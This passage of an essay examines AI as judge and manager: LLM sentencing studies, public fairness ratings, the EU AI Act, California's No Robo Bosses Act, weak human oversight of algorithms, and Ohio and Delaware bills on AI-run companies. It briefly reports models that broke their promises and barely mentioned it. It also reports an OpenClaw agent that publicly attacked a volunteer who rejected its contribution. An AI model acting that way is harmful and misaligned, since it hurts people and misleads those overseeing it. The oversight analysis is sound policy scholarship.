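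*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model tested came closer to the judges' average criminal sentence than the judges did, and suggests that models can sentence more accurately. This measure favours any model whose sentences are close to the average. Suppose five judges sentence the same burglar to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. They differ from their average of 4 years by 1.2 years on average, so a model that picks 4.5 years scores better because it differs by only 0.5. But if the judge who chose 2 years had noticed a good reason for leniency that the others missed, the measure would still penalise her sentence. A model can therefore score well by giving moderate sentences, whether or not it would recognise an exceptional case.

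### Bias or judgement

The difference between the judges and GPT-4o could mean that the judges made a mistake that a system without feeling avoids. It could also mean that they saw something the rule left out, and that knowing when to make an exception is part of judging. Posner and Saran favour the second explanation. Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U* quotes them as writing that the "apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. Posner and Saran also point out that GPT-4o decided much as students did, and that few people would want students to replace judges.

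This argument from students is weaker than it looks, because judges' long experience doesn't show that all their habits are good. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or telling when a witness is lying, and still be worse at keeping a defendant's personality out of a question of law.

The particular case also makes the second reading hard to defend. The appeal depended on what "aiding and abetting" means, and the answer has to be the same for everyone. A judge who holds that the law requires specific direction when Horvat is the defendant must hold the same for Vuković. If Horvat's regret deserves some recognition, it should affect his sentence, where the law allows judges to consider it. Spamann and colleagues also found that the judges' sentences depended on whether the instructions used 10, 25 or 40 years as an example, which suggests that at least some of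 what moves judges in these experiments is error rather than wisdom.

The judges' silence about sympathy is a further difficulty. If they freed Horvat because they thought the rule should bend for a man who was sorry, they could have said so, but they wrote about precedent instead. Perhaps they did not know what had influenced them, or knew it was not a respectable reason. *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski, 2015) notes that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the parties. The judges accounted for their choice no better than the language models that broke their promises and barely mentioned it.

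However, the judges sometimes had legal grounds for not following the precedent. Six of those who read the decision favouring the defence discussed it, declined to follow it and upheld the conviction. Three of them made the ordinary legal argument that the remark about specific direction was dicta, meaning that the earlier court had not needed it to decide its case and so later courts were not bound by it. GPT-4o may have followed the remark because it read the precedent less critically, rather than because it lacked sympathy.

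Rules sometimes need exceptions. Suppose a tenant misses the deadline for appealing her eviction by one day because a court clerk gave her the wrong date. The deadline exists to stop people from delaying, and she did not delay. A judge who applies it anyway has arguably missed the point of the rule. But one can see this by thinking about what the deadline is for, without feeling anything for the tenant. Sympathy may prompt a judge to think about that purpose, but it can equally prompt her to do so for a charming tenant and not for a rude one with the same excuse.

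A judge who feels that a rule is unjust may still follow it. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, told Rapoport that if the law compels a bad result she will "hold my nose and do it". She may add a footnote saying she dislikes the outcome, urge the higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers beforehand that they should settle. Her feelings affect how she handles the case but not her verdict. In an experiment that records only whether a judge affirmed or reversed, she would look the same as GPT-4o.

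Posner and Saran suspect that whether humans or language models make better judges depends less on progress in AI than on old disputes in legal philosophy. Experiments could address part of the question, though. Researchers could start by varying Horvat's nationality and his remorse separately. They could then give judges two kinds of case, one in which applying the rule defeats its purpose, as with the tenant's deadline, and one in which a party is merely likeable. Judges who bend the rule only when applying it would defeat its purpose are showing judgement. If they bend it as readily for likeable people, the first reading is right.

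Another test would be to show each judge both versions of the file after she has decided one. If she says Horvat and Vuković should have different outcomes and can defend this to colleagues, she stands by the difference. If she is embarrassed and changes her vote, she considers the difference a mistake. Spamann and Klöhn's design could not test this because each judge saw only one general.

Even if judges passed these tests, they might not have needed sympathy to do so. Finding out would require giving the same cases to models trained to look for the purpose of a rule, and perhaps to patients like E.V.R., who lack normal emotional guidance but keep their knowledge. If the models made an exception for the tenant but not for the charmer, the performance claim would be much less persuasive in law. If they kept getting such cases wrong after better training, defenders of the claim would have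 the kind of evidence they now lack.

### Whether people would accept a machine's verdict

A court needs people to accept its decisions, including the people who lose. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked ordinary Americans to rate the fairness of imaginary proceedings. They varied whether the judge was a human or a machine, whether the parties got a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge reached the decision. Participants rated proceedings with a human judge as fairer, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap.

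People rated the machine higher when it offered a hearing and when its decision was intelligible. Chen and colleagues conclude that these features together can reduce the gap, and perhaps eliminate it, when the machine is compared with a human judge who offers less. They call this "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison is practical because many people with small claims never get a hearing before a human. A human judge who listens and explains her decision still keeps an advantage.

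Doubts about whether a machine would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly affected the ratings more than doubts about whether it could understand the litigant's point of view. If people thought a judge had to feel something, one would expect understanding to matter more. The participants were mostly worried about performance, and better machines could remove that worry.

The participants rated imaginary cases in which they had no stake. Someone who has just lost custody of her children might care much more about whether the judge understood her. Ratings can also reward the appearance of fairness. A hearing makes a proceeding fairer only if what people say there can change the decision for a good reason, but people might rate a polite model just as highly if its decisions disregarded what they said. In a later survey by Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel, people thought it fairer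 to use algorithms to gather information in a case than to analyse it or choose the outcome, which is roughly how several institutions now divide the work.

### Who signs the decision

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows courts to use AI but classifies as high-risk the systems that help judges research or apply the law. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides interpretation but does not itself create a ban.

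The recital treats these systems as high-risk because of the danger of bias, error and opacity, and because of their possible effects on democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. The first group of reasons concerns accuracy and whether anyone can check a decision, the second concerns legitimacy, and neither involves consciousness. The sentence about human-driven decisions gives no separate reason, so someone who believes that only a conscious being can judge may agree with it but cannot use it as support.

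Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute, has gone further. Bridget McCormack is president of the American Arbitration Association, one of the largest bodies that organise arbitration. When she was chief justice of Michigan, she reviewed complaints that lower courts had ignored key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case, according to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. Under her, the association built an AI arbitrator, which it introduced in late 2025 for construction disputes that the parties are willing to have decided on documents alone. The program summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summaries, and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and signs it.

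The argument for the program is that it saves time and money and, as Feiner reports, has enough time for all its cases. Letting the parties correct the summaries is a modest version of the hearing that Chen and colleagues tested. The association presents the human arbitrator as a safeguard for accuracy and trust, and the arbitrator's signature also makes someone accountable for the award. Another motive is legal, since an award is worth little if courts won't enforce it. French law, for example, allows only natural persons to act as arbitrators in domestic cases. That rule excludes companies as well as machines, even though conscious people would make a company's decisions, so it can hardly rest on a theory about experience.

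Some courts are trying a similar division of labour. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of judging in which a language model contributes to the written opinion while the human judge keeps control and responsibility. It groups the objections as technical, epistemic, procedural and concerned with legitimacy. Much of the work to be shared is writing the reasons, and a judge who signs reasons she did not work out may find them hard to defend later. Human judges already sign opinions drafted by their clerks, but a clerk can explain why she wrote a passage. Posner's first objection to replacing judges is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, though his own account of the official story implies that the same is often true of judges.

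Posner still wants a person to decide the closest cases. In his lecture he asked for "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He wanted someone other people could argue with or about, and did not suggest that the human would get a better result. Being conscious does not improve a coin flip. A person who signs a decision fills this role only if they have read the file and are prepared to reject the draft. Studies of people who review automated decisions give some reason to doubt that reviewers meet these conditions.

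## The ban on dismissal by machine alone and human judgement as work

On 30 September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed a law that requires a human to review a machine's recommendation to dismiss an employee before the employer acts on it. Its supporters call it the No Robo Bosses Act, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The reviewer is a little like an arbitrator who signs an award drafted by software, except that the reviewer will usually work for one of the parties.

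### What the Act requires

The Act covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human discretion, and materially affects people. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies on it "primarily" must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the software's output, or other material such as personnel files, samples of the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it.

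The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. The notice must name someone the employee can contact for more information, who need not be the reviewer. The employee can ask for a description of the data about her, but the Act gives her no right of appeal.

The penalty is $500 per violation, and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the Act does not itself let employees sue, though some may try to sue under a separate statute on labour violations. Once someone shows that an employer used software to make such a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

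The Act does not define "primarily". Suppose a warehouse's software lists everyone whose productivity has been low for three weeks, and a supervisor confirms each name before the warehouse dismisses that worker. If she knows the workers and often strikes names off, the employer could argue that the software only drew her attention to certain people. If she has confirmed 500 names in a row, she seems to have contributed little. Employers have a reason to describe the software's role as minor, because then they need neither the review nor the notice.

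Earlier versions were stricter. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). As late as June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the new bill still covered contractors and required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". The final text only requires the reviewer to corroborate the decision, and she can do so with the same data the software used.

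The committee describes a company whose cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. If such a system recommended dismissing a driver for braking sharply six times, a reviewer who opened the log would find that the count was correct. She would learn about the other cars from the video or from the driver, but the Act does not require her to watch the video or speak to him.

### The European rule

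The European Union has had a similar rule for longer. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

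Article 22 is broader than the Californian Act in some ways. It applies to loans and benefits as well as jobs, and protects contractors. It also lets the person affected take part, whereas the Californian reviewer can finish her work before the employee knows anything is wrong. But the word "solely" seems to make the article easy to avoid, since an employer could have someone click "approve" on each decision.

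Regulators and courts have partly closed the loophole of nominal human review. European data protection authorities advise that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, not just make a token gesture. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. That brings the European "solely" closer to the Californian "primarily". In the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the removals, but the court found the review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to do. The final Californian Act would not help a driver who is legally a contractor, because it covers only employees.

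The European rule replaced a similar provision in a 1995 directive. While drafting that provision, the European Commission worried that people would give too much weight to a computer's result because it looked objective, and so abandon their own responsibility. This argument is about how people behave, so it would be the same if the computer were conscious.

### Errors, control and souls

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the Californian Act, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", and his office defended the Act by citing software errors that had led to people losing their jobs (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). The committee added that these systems can learn bias from their data and misjudge the complexity of human behaviour, and that their reasoning is often hard to inspect.

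These reasons concern performance and power. They would be somewhat weaker if the software became more accurate. Human managers also make mistakes and discriminate. The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents argued that the bill would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias.

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the union federation that sponsored the Act, appealed to "the dignity of work" and told CBS News that no "non-humans" should be able to fire or discipline anyone. *CA Legislature OK's McNerney's 'No Robo Bosses Act' to Ensure Human Oversight*, an earlier release from McNerney's office about the vetoed bill, quotes a union president who went further and said that bosses should have souls, which is close to the standing claim. The union president may mean that someone who takes away your livelihood should know what it is to need one, which is roughly what Véliz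 said about pain.

If that is the aim, the Act does little to achieve it. The reviewer doesn't have to meet the employee, who will get a written notice, perhaps by email, and nobody has to tell her in person. A law meant to guarantee that another person understood what the dismissal would do to her would require a conversation before the decision. One can defend the Act as a minimum that unions can build on, but its provisions fit the worry about errors much better than the worry that machines lack experience.

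### The IBM slide

People who support such laws often cite a slogan that supposedly comes from IBM. The usual version is that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision.

Its origin is poorly documented. The source is a photograph of a page, posted on Twitter in 2017 by someone who said the page came from an internal IBM training course in 1979. The programmer Simon Willison collected what was known about it in a 2025 blog post. The page had apparently turned up among a former employee's papers, and a flood later destroyed it. IBM's archivists were asked for a copy and could not find one, although local offices often produced material that nobody archived. The page may well be genuine, but the only evidence for its date and source is the photograph and the recollection of the person who posted it, and nothing suggests that it was IBM policy.

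The slogan gives no reason why a computer can't be accountable, and in 1979 it hardly needed one. But its ban on computers making management decisions rests on an unstated assumption that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. The Air Canada case is a counterexample, since the chatbot gave the answer and the airline was held accountable for it. The slogan, which does not mention experience, is a good argument for making somebody accountable for every decision a machine makes, but a weaker one for having that person make the decision.

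### Forecasts about who will do the judging

If laws keep requiring human reviewers, more people will be employed to make judgements. Some economists expect the market to have the same effect, because machines will do most of the predicting and producing while people keep judging and taking responsibility. The forecasts differ on what will stay scarce.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who use "judgement" to mean working out the payoffs of a decision, found in their 2018 work that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers the return to others. Suppose, for example, that a bank refuses all applicants without collateral because it cannot tell which of them will repay. A loan officer who can spot an unusually promising applicant is valuable because she changes the bank's answer from no to yes. Once software predicts repayment well, the bank accepts most of those applicants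 anyway and needs her skill less. But it now makes many more loans, so it has more use for an officer who notices when a loan that will be repaid is still a bad idea, perhaps because the borrower would have to sell his house to repay it.

Neither officer's value depends on her having experience. The second keeps her value only until software can learn from her refusals what she notices.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think that models of this kind reserve too much for people, because systems that plan and act for themselves increasingly supply the judgement as well. They expect the scarce resource to be verification, meaning finding out whether a machine did what someone wanted. Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing does, but checking is limited by the time people have.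 Firms can automate safely when both costs are low, but when only automation is cheap, they will be tempted to use the output unchecked. For instance, checking whether an employee clocked in late takes seconds, but finding out whether a nurse was right to be short with a patient may take an afternoon.

On this view, people will direct machines, check and insure the machines' work, or do work that nobody can measure, such as work valued for human connection. Catalini and colleagues divided the work on their own paper this way. They thank four chatbots for the "execution", credit themselves with the intent and the verification, and claim any errors as their own.

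But they don't think the arrangement is stable. Junior staff learn to judge by doing routine work, so a firm that automates this work will eventually run out of people who can check the results. Senior staff turn what they know into training data for their replacements. A firm might have AI check AI, but the checkers may miss the same errors. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, cites a study by Kohli of nine leading language models acting as judges, which together provided about as much information as two independent votes. The figure applies only to the tasks Kohli tested, but it is a reason to be wary of treating agreement among models as corroboration.

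Most of this forecast would hold even if experience had nothing to do with judgement. Checking remains a human job because machines make correlated mistakes and people are slow to learn what only practice teaches. Insuring the outcome takes money and a legal identity, which companies already have, so it isn't a distinctively human job. Catalini and colleagues suggest that human intuition may be a way of processing data that machines will one day handle too. The exception may be work that depends on human connection. A dying patient may want company from someone who feels something and, like the friend who received Zed's apology, would feel cheated by a good imitation.

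Lovén's *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) starts from the observation that competent-looking judgement now costs almost nothing. This especially threatens courts, universities and licensing bodies, because judgement is what they produce. According to the paper, verification, legitimacy and authentic provenance (knowing where something really came from) remain scarce. Legitimacy depends on what people accept. If they refused to accept a machine's verdicts because they believed that only a conscious being can judge, human judges would keep their jobs whether or not the belief was true. But those jobs would then depend on public opinion, and in experiments by Chen and colleagues, people seemed to worry more about accuracy than about understanding.

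Judgement becomes scarce in one of these accounts and abundant in another, but Hill argues that the word means different things in each. He separates predicting, evaluating against a criterion, judging which grounds matter, and authorising an action. For example, software might predict that an employee will miss more shifts and find that he has already broken the attendance rule. Someone still has to judge whether the rule should count against a man who is nursing his dying mother, and someone with the authority to commit the company has to dismiss him or keep him. The first two steps can come to require very few resources while the others still require many. Hill does not assume that a human must do the rest, and he notes that human reviewers can be biased or overloaded too.

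In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue from experiments that people should move towards specifying, checking and overseeing what machines do. They find that this shift is "barely visible" in labour-market data so far.

### What happens to reviewers

The forecasts assume that people can check machines well. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, tested that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require the human's contribution to be "meaningful". Green compared what the policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly cannot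 do it. They defer to the software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and explanations of its output do not reliably help.

Green's second conclusion, that such policies make things worse, is more troubling. He thinks they reassure everyone that a human is in charge, so governments adopt faulty software they might otherwise have rejected, and the vendor and the agency can both blame the reviewer. Before the public approves an algorithm's use, he wants agencies to show that it is suitable and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Green did not watch reviewers at work under the 41 policies, and some of them may do better than the experiments suggest. But it is sensible to put the burden of proof on those who want to use the software. The Californian Act requires an employer to have a reviewer, but not to provide evidence that reviewing catches mistakes.

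More recent summaries offer qualified support. Margondai and colleagues report that simply combining a person with an AI system often gives worse results than the better of the two alone. The largest analysis they cite pooled 106 experiments, but its results vary widely, and it mostly covers simple systems that predate today's language models. They also discuss a study in which experienced doctors' rate of detecting bowel growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance became routine. A loss of skill would also make the doctors worse at checking the AI. But the study included only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so it is only preliminary evidence.

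In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators believed it was closed and made the accident worse, and early accounts blamed them. Another is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off when the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots had to fly by hand. Because of automation, they had little practice at doing so in such conditions.

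Elish picked these accidents to illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but she argues that they had to answer for situations they had limited control over.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, describe a similar condition, "nominal responsibility", in which someone is formally responsible for a decision or a system but has no real authority over it. They derived the category by coding passages from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, originally collected for a broader project. Only three passages from the papers and three from the interviews support it. They caution that such counts do not measure how common a condition is, so nominal responsibility could be widespread, but this study provides little evidence that it is. Their definition also leaves out a person who has full authority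 to reject a recommendation but no time to find out whether she should.

Nguyen and colleagues also found the opposite arrangement, where a machine is visible and no human is. An agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a programming project. The agent had a human-looking identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. A named reviewer might have been blamed unfairly for the attack, but people could have questioned her about it.

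One of their categories is directly relevant to premise 3. They hold that AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility because they have no consciousness, no concept of punishment and no ability to learn from sanctions, and that better engineering will not change this. The passages they coded show that many writers and practitioners believe something like this, but not that it is true. The three deficiencies also differ, because engineers could presumably build a system that learns from sanctions, for example by changing its behaviour when it loses a deposit, whether or not they could make it conscious.

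### Six minutes a case

A large delivery company's software might recommend 300 warnings, suspensions and dismissals a week. If the company gives one person 30 hours a week to review them, she has 6 minutes for each case. Reading the recommendation might take two minutes and checking the log another three, which leaves one minute to record her decision. A 20-minute phone call with a driver would use up the time for more than three cases.

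Suppose 30 of the 300 recommendations are wrong, and in 6 minutes she can catch the 10 most obvious ones. Then the company punishes 20 people a week by mistake, and each one who gets a notice will read that a human corroborated the decision. The company has probably complied with the Act, because the Act sets no minimum time for a review.

The reviewer can answer for her check of the log, but hardly for the dismissal itself. If someone asks whether the log matches the recommendation, she can say yes and explain how she checked. If the driver who braked six times asks why he deserved to lose his job, she can only repeat the software's reasons.

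The manager who allotted 30 hours to 300 cases is better placed than the reviewer to answer for it. He could have hired more reviewers or bought better software, much as the research leader in the example from Baum and colleagues could have taken precautions before letting an agent handle her letters. The Act allows for holding him responsible, since it fines the employer and not the reviewer, but inside the company the reviewer's name appears on the file.

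The reviewer is conscious the whole time. She may have been dismissed herself once and remember what it was like. But her experience can't affect the decision unless she learns the relevant facts, and in 6 minutes she may never learn that the driver was braking to avoid a child. So even if judgement does require experience, requiring a human guarantees only that someone with experience is present, not that anyone judges the case.

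More time would help, but if a proper review takes 45 minutes, the reviewer can do 40 a week, and the company would need seven or eight people like her to do all 300. It could instead ask her to spend 4 minutes on each of 270 routine cases, which would leave 24 minutes for each of the other 30. Somebody would then have to decide which cases are routine. If the software sends her only the cases where it reports low confidence, she will not see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Hill observes that a threshold of this kind implicitly allocates decision rights, and that formal accountability is worth little when the accountable person lacks the relevant grounds or the ability to intervene.

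She also needs information that did not come from the software, most obviously the driver's own account, but also the video. Knowing how often the system has been wrong, and in what kinds of cases, would help her spend her time where mistakes are likely.

Finally, she needs the power to reject a recommendation without being penalised for it. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a two-page explanation, a reviewer with 6 minutes will approve. The same will happen if her manager treats each rejection as a delay. If she finds that the cameras keep flagging drivers for other people's driving, rejecting the cases one by one is a poor remedy, so a reviewer should be able to have the company stop using the system until it is fixed.

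The company cannot tell from its figures whether any of this is working. If she approves 98% of recommendations, the software may be excellent or she may have stopped reading. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, and deal with it by inserting images of weapons into some scans. The company could plant recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many she rejects. These tests become more important as the software improves, because a reviewer who sees a real mistake only once in 50 cases gets little practice at noticing one. If she misses most of the planted errors, the company could hire more reviewers, or set the software to flag 40 cases a week and leave the rest to supervisors who know the drivers.

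## The Ohio and Delaware bills on machines as company managers

California's law assumes that a company has human managers who may rely too much on software. Proposals in Ohio and Delaware concern companies in which software is the manager. The Ohio bill would void any such appointment, while the Delaware draft would create a kind of company that must have an AI in charge.

Software already does some of this work. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. An AI agent is a program that takes actions toward a goal without a person approving each step.

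### Ohio's declaration

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* in September 2025. Its central section declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and provides that none may become a legal person or "be considered to possess consciousness". The definition of AI includes any software that can simulate humanlike functions such as problem solving, so it probably covers a chess program as well as a chatbot.

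Under the next three sections, an AI may not marry a human or another AI, own property, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. Any attempt to marry or appoint one has no legal effect, and any assets an AI generates belong to the person responsible for it.

Most of the remaining sections concern harm. The owner or user who "directed or employed" the AI is responsible for harm it causes, even if someone misused it. Developers and manufacturers are liable for defects that cause harm, as the makers of other products are. Owners must supervise any system that could foreseeably affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so may count as negligence. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not excuse them. The AI itself cannot be liable.

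Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), written for the legislature's research service, points out that the bill defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that a system's makers neither programmed nor expected, but then never uses the term. Disputes are most likely over unexpected behaviour. If a bookkeeping agent starts lending out the company's money, the agent's owner will say that he never directed it to, though the bill would probably still make him liable for having employed it.

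The ban on AI managers looks easy to get round. A company could appoint a human manager who signs whatever the software recommends. Her appointment would be valid, the AI would hold no office, and the business would run much as it would with the AI in charge. The owner would still have a duty to supervise, but the bill doesn't specify how much supervision is enough. The manager could therefore be in the same position as the reviewer with six minutes a case.

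In April 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' official page *House Bill 469* showed the bill still before the House Technology and Innovation Committee. It lapses if it does not pass before the legislature's two-year session closes at the end of the year. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* summarises a nearly identical proposal, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, which followed a similar bill in 2025.

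At least three states have already banned personhood for AI without declaring anything about sentience: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three laws also deny personhood to animals. Legislators presumably know that a dog can feel pain, so a lack of feeling can't be what everything denied personhood under these laws has in common.

### Whether liability depends on sentience

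The Ohio bill puts its declaration near the beginning, as if the rest followed from it. In effect, the bill enacts premise 4, that machines have no experience, and a version of the conclusion, but it omits the premises that are supposed to connect them.

The liability rules would work just as well without the declaration. None of them mentions sentience, and the law already makes people pay for harm done by beings that feel. A dog's owner often has to pay when the dog bites a visitor, and a haulage firm pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist during a delivery. Under the bill, an AI can't be liable because the law would not recognise it as a person and it would have nothing to pay with. A lack of feeling doesn't explain this, since companies don't feel and can still be liable, as BP was.

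Under the Ohio bill, courts would have to treat an AI system as nonsentient even if it turned out to be conscious. This wouldn't change anything for people the system had harmed, since its owner or user would still have to compensate them, but it would matter to the system itself. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites an essay by Judge Katherine Forrest, who thinks evidence of sentience might force the law to consider giving an AI rights like a human's or protections like an animal's. A court could hardly grant either under the bill, whatever the evidence.

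The declaration would also affect how owners supervise their systems. An owner who must keep a system under control can retrain it, wipe its memory or delete it. These are repairs if the system feels nothing, but they may harm it if it can suffer, and the bill gives the owner no legal reason to take that into account.

So the declaration is mainly about what people owe to machines, a question List also separated from what machines can be responsible for. Its supporters may want it for that reason. But it adds no protection for accident victims, and it might slightly weaken the protection they have. If the liability rules seem to rest on a factual claim about machines, an owner's lawyer could use evidence against that claim to dispute the owner's liability.

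### Delaware's company with an AI manager

Delaware has outsized influence over company law because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the state's bill. The 2 June 2026 version, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

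An AIC has a manager and a member. The manager must be an AI agent, which runs the business and has to document every action in a signed record. If the company loses its manager, the member has 30 days to appoint another AI and runs the business in the meantime. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days, so a human can manage one only temporarily.

An AIC can have only one member, who owns the company and receives its profits. The member can be a person or an ordinary Delaware business, but in the trial that the draft sets up, it would have to be a business. An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, which rules out a chain consisting only of AI-run companies.

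The member must put in enough cash to make the company "adequately capitalized" and keep it that way. Among other things, the company must have enough capital for its line of business, be able to pay its debts as they come due, and own assets worth more than its debts plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State.

In return, the member gets limited liability, so creditors can take what the company owns but not what the member owns. But the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. If the AIC had too little capital when the harm occurred, the member also loses its protection against claims that the AIC was merely its instrument or agent.

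Claims of fraud usually require evidence of what somebody knew or intended. Under the draft, courts would presume that an AI agent knows any fact it possesses or could derive from its abilities and training, and that it intended both its actions and the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. The draft never mentions consciousness. It treats knowledge and intention as functional states, or at least has courts proceed as if the agent had them. Prosecutors had to prove that Kenneth Parks acted voluntarily, whereas under the draft a court would start by assuming that the agent meant to do what it did.

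The presumption about knowledge is very broad. Suppose an agent that orders supplies for a cleaning firm has read enough chemistry to work out that two of the products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. The AIC would presumably count as knowing this even if the agent had never worked it out. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary on the draft by the law firm Fasken, says it is still uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice.

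AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state exempts selected businesses from particular rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would choose the participants, and nobody could appeal its choices. An AIC could deal only with other organisations, not individuals, and would first have to tell them that the state did not endorse it and when the test would end. Each test could last up to 24 months, the sandbox would close after 30, and the Act would expire after 36 unless legislators extended it. Officials could shut an AIC down early, and every participant would have to swear that it was technically able to terminate its agent.

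Participants would have to keep their records for two years after the trial and show them to the sandbox's administrator on request, but the public would have no right to see what they submitted. Krista Griffith, a state representative who sits on the subcommittee behind the draft, said an attorney would review the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The June version does not require an attorney's review.

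Delaware's proposal would leave some positions closed to machines, since the state's licensing law bars nonhuman entities from holding nursing and medical licences. On paper, an AI could manage a company that supplies nurses to hospitals but could not work as a nurse.

### Arguments over the Delaware draft

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) gives the main reasons in favour. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They think that agents will soon run businesses whatever the law says, that a ban would fail, and that without an American legal form the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. People with a claim could sue an AIC, which would have capital set aside to pay them. This argument is about accountability and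 compensation, so its strength doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious.

Delaware also has a financial motive. According to Fasken, fees and taxes from companies reportedly bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been competing for that business. The Secretary of State has indicated that income from AICs is part of the rationale.

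Several law professors doubt that the state has thought enough about harm. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall plan for dealing with the consequences of AI-run companies. He adds in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the proposal doesn't make clear whether officials would keep hazardous businesses out of the trial. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker of the University of California expects an "overly generous liability shield", as TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

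Fasken describes another objection, which comes closer to the claim about experience. Managers behave well partly because their company might have to pay damages, but also because they could lose their jobs, reputations or freedom, and because they have consciences. An AI manager has none of these restraints unless somebody builds in a substitute. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar point about prison when Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a "non-human corporation" that could do without human shareholders. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), Milei answered that authorities could still fine such a company, disable it, seize its assets or dissolve it. Authorities could do so, but the threat would deter only software that gave weight to such losses.

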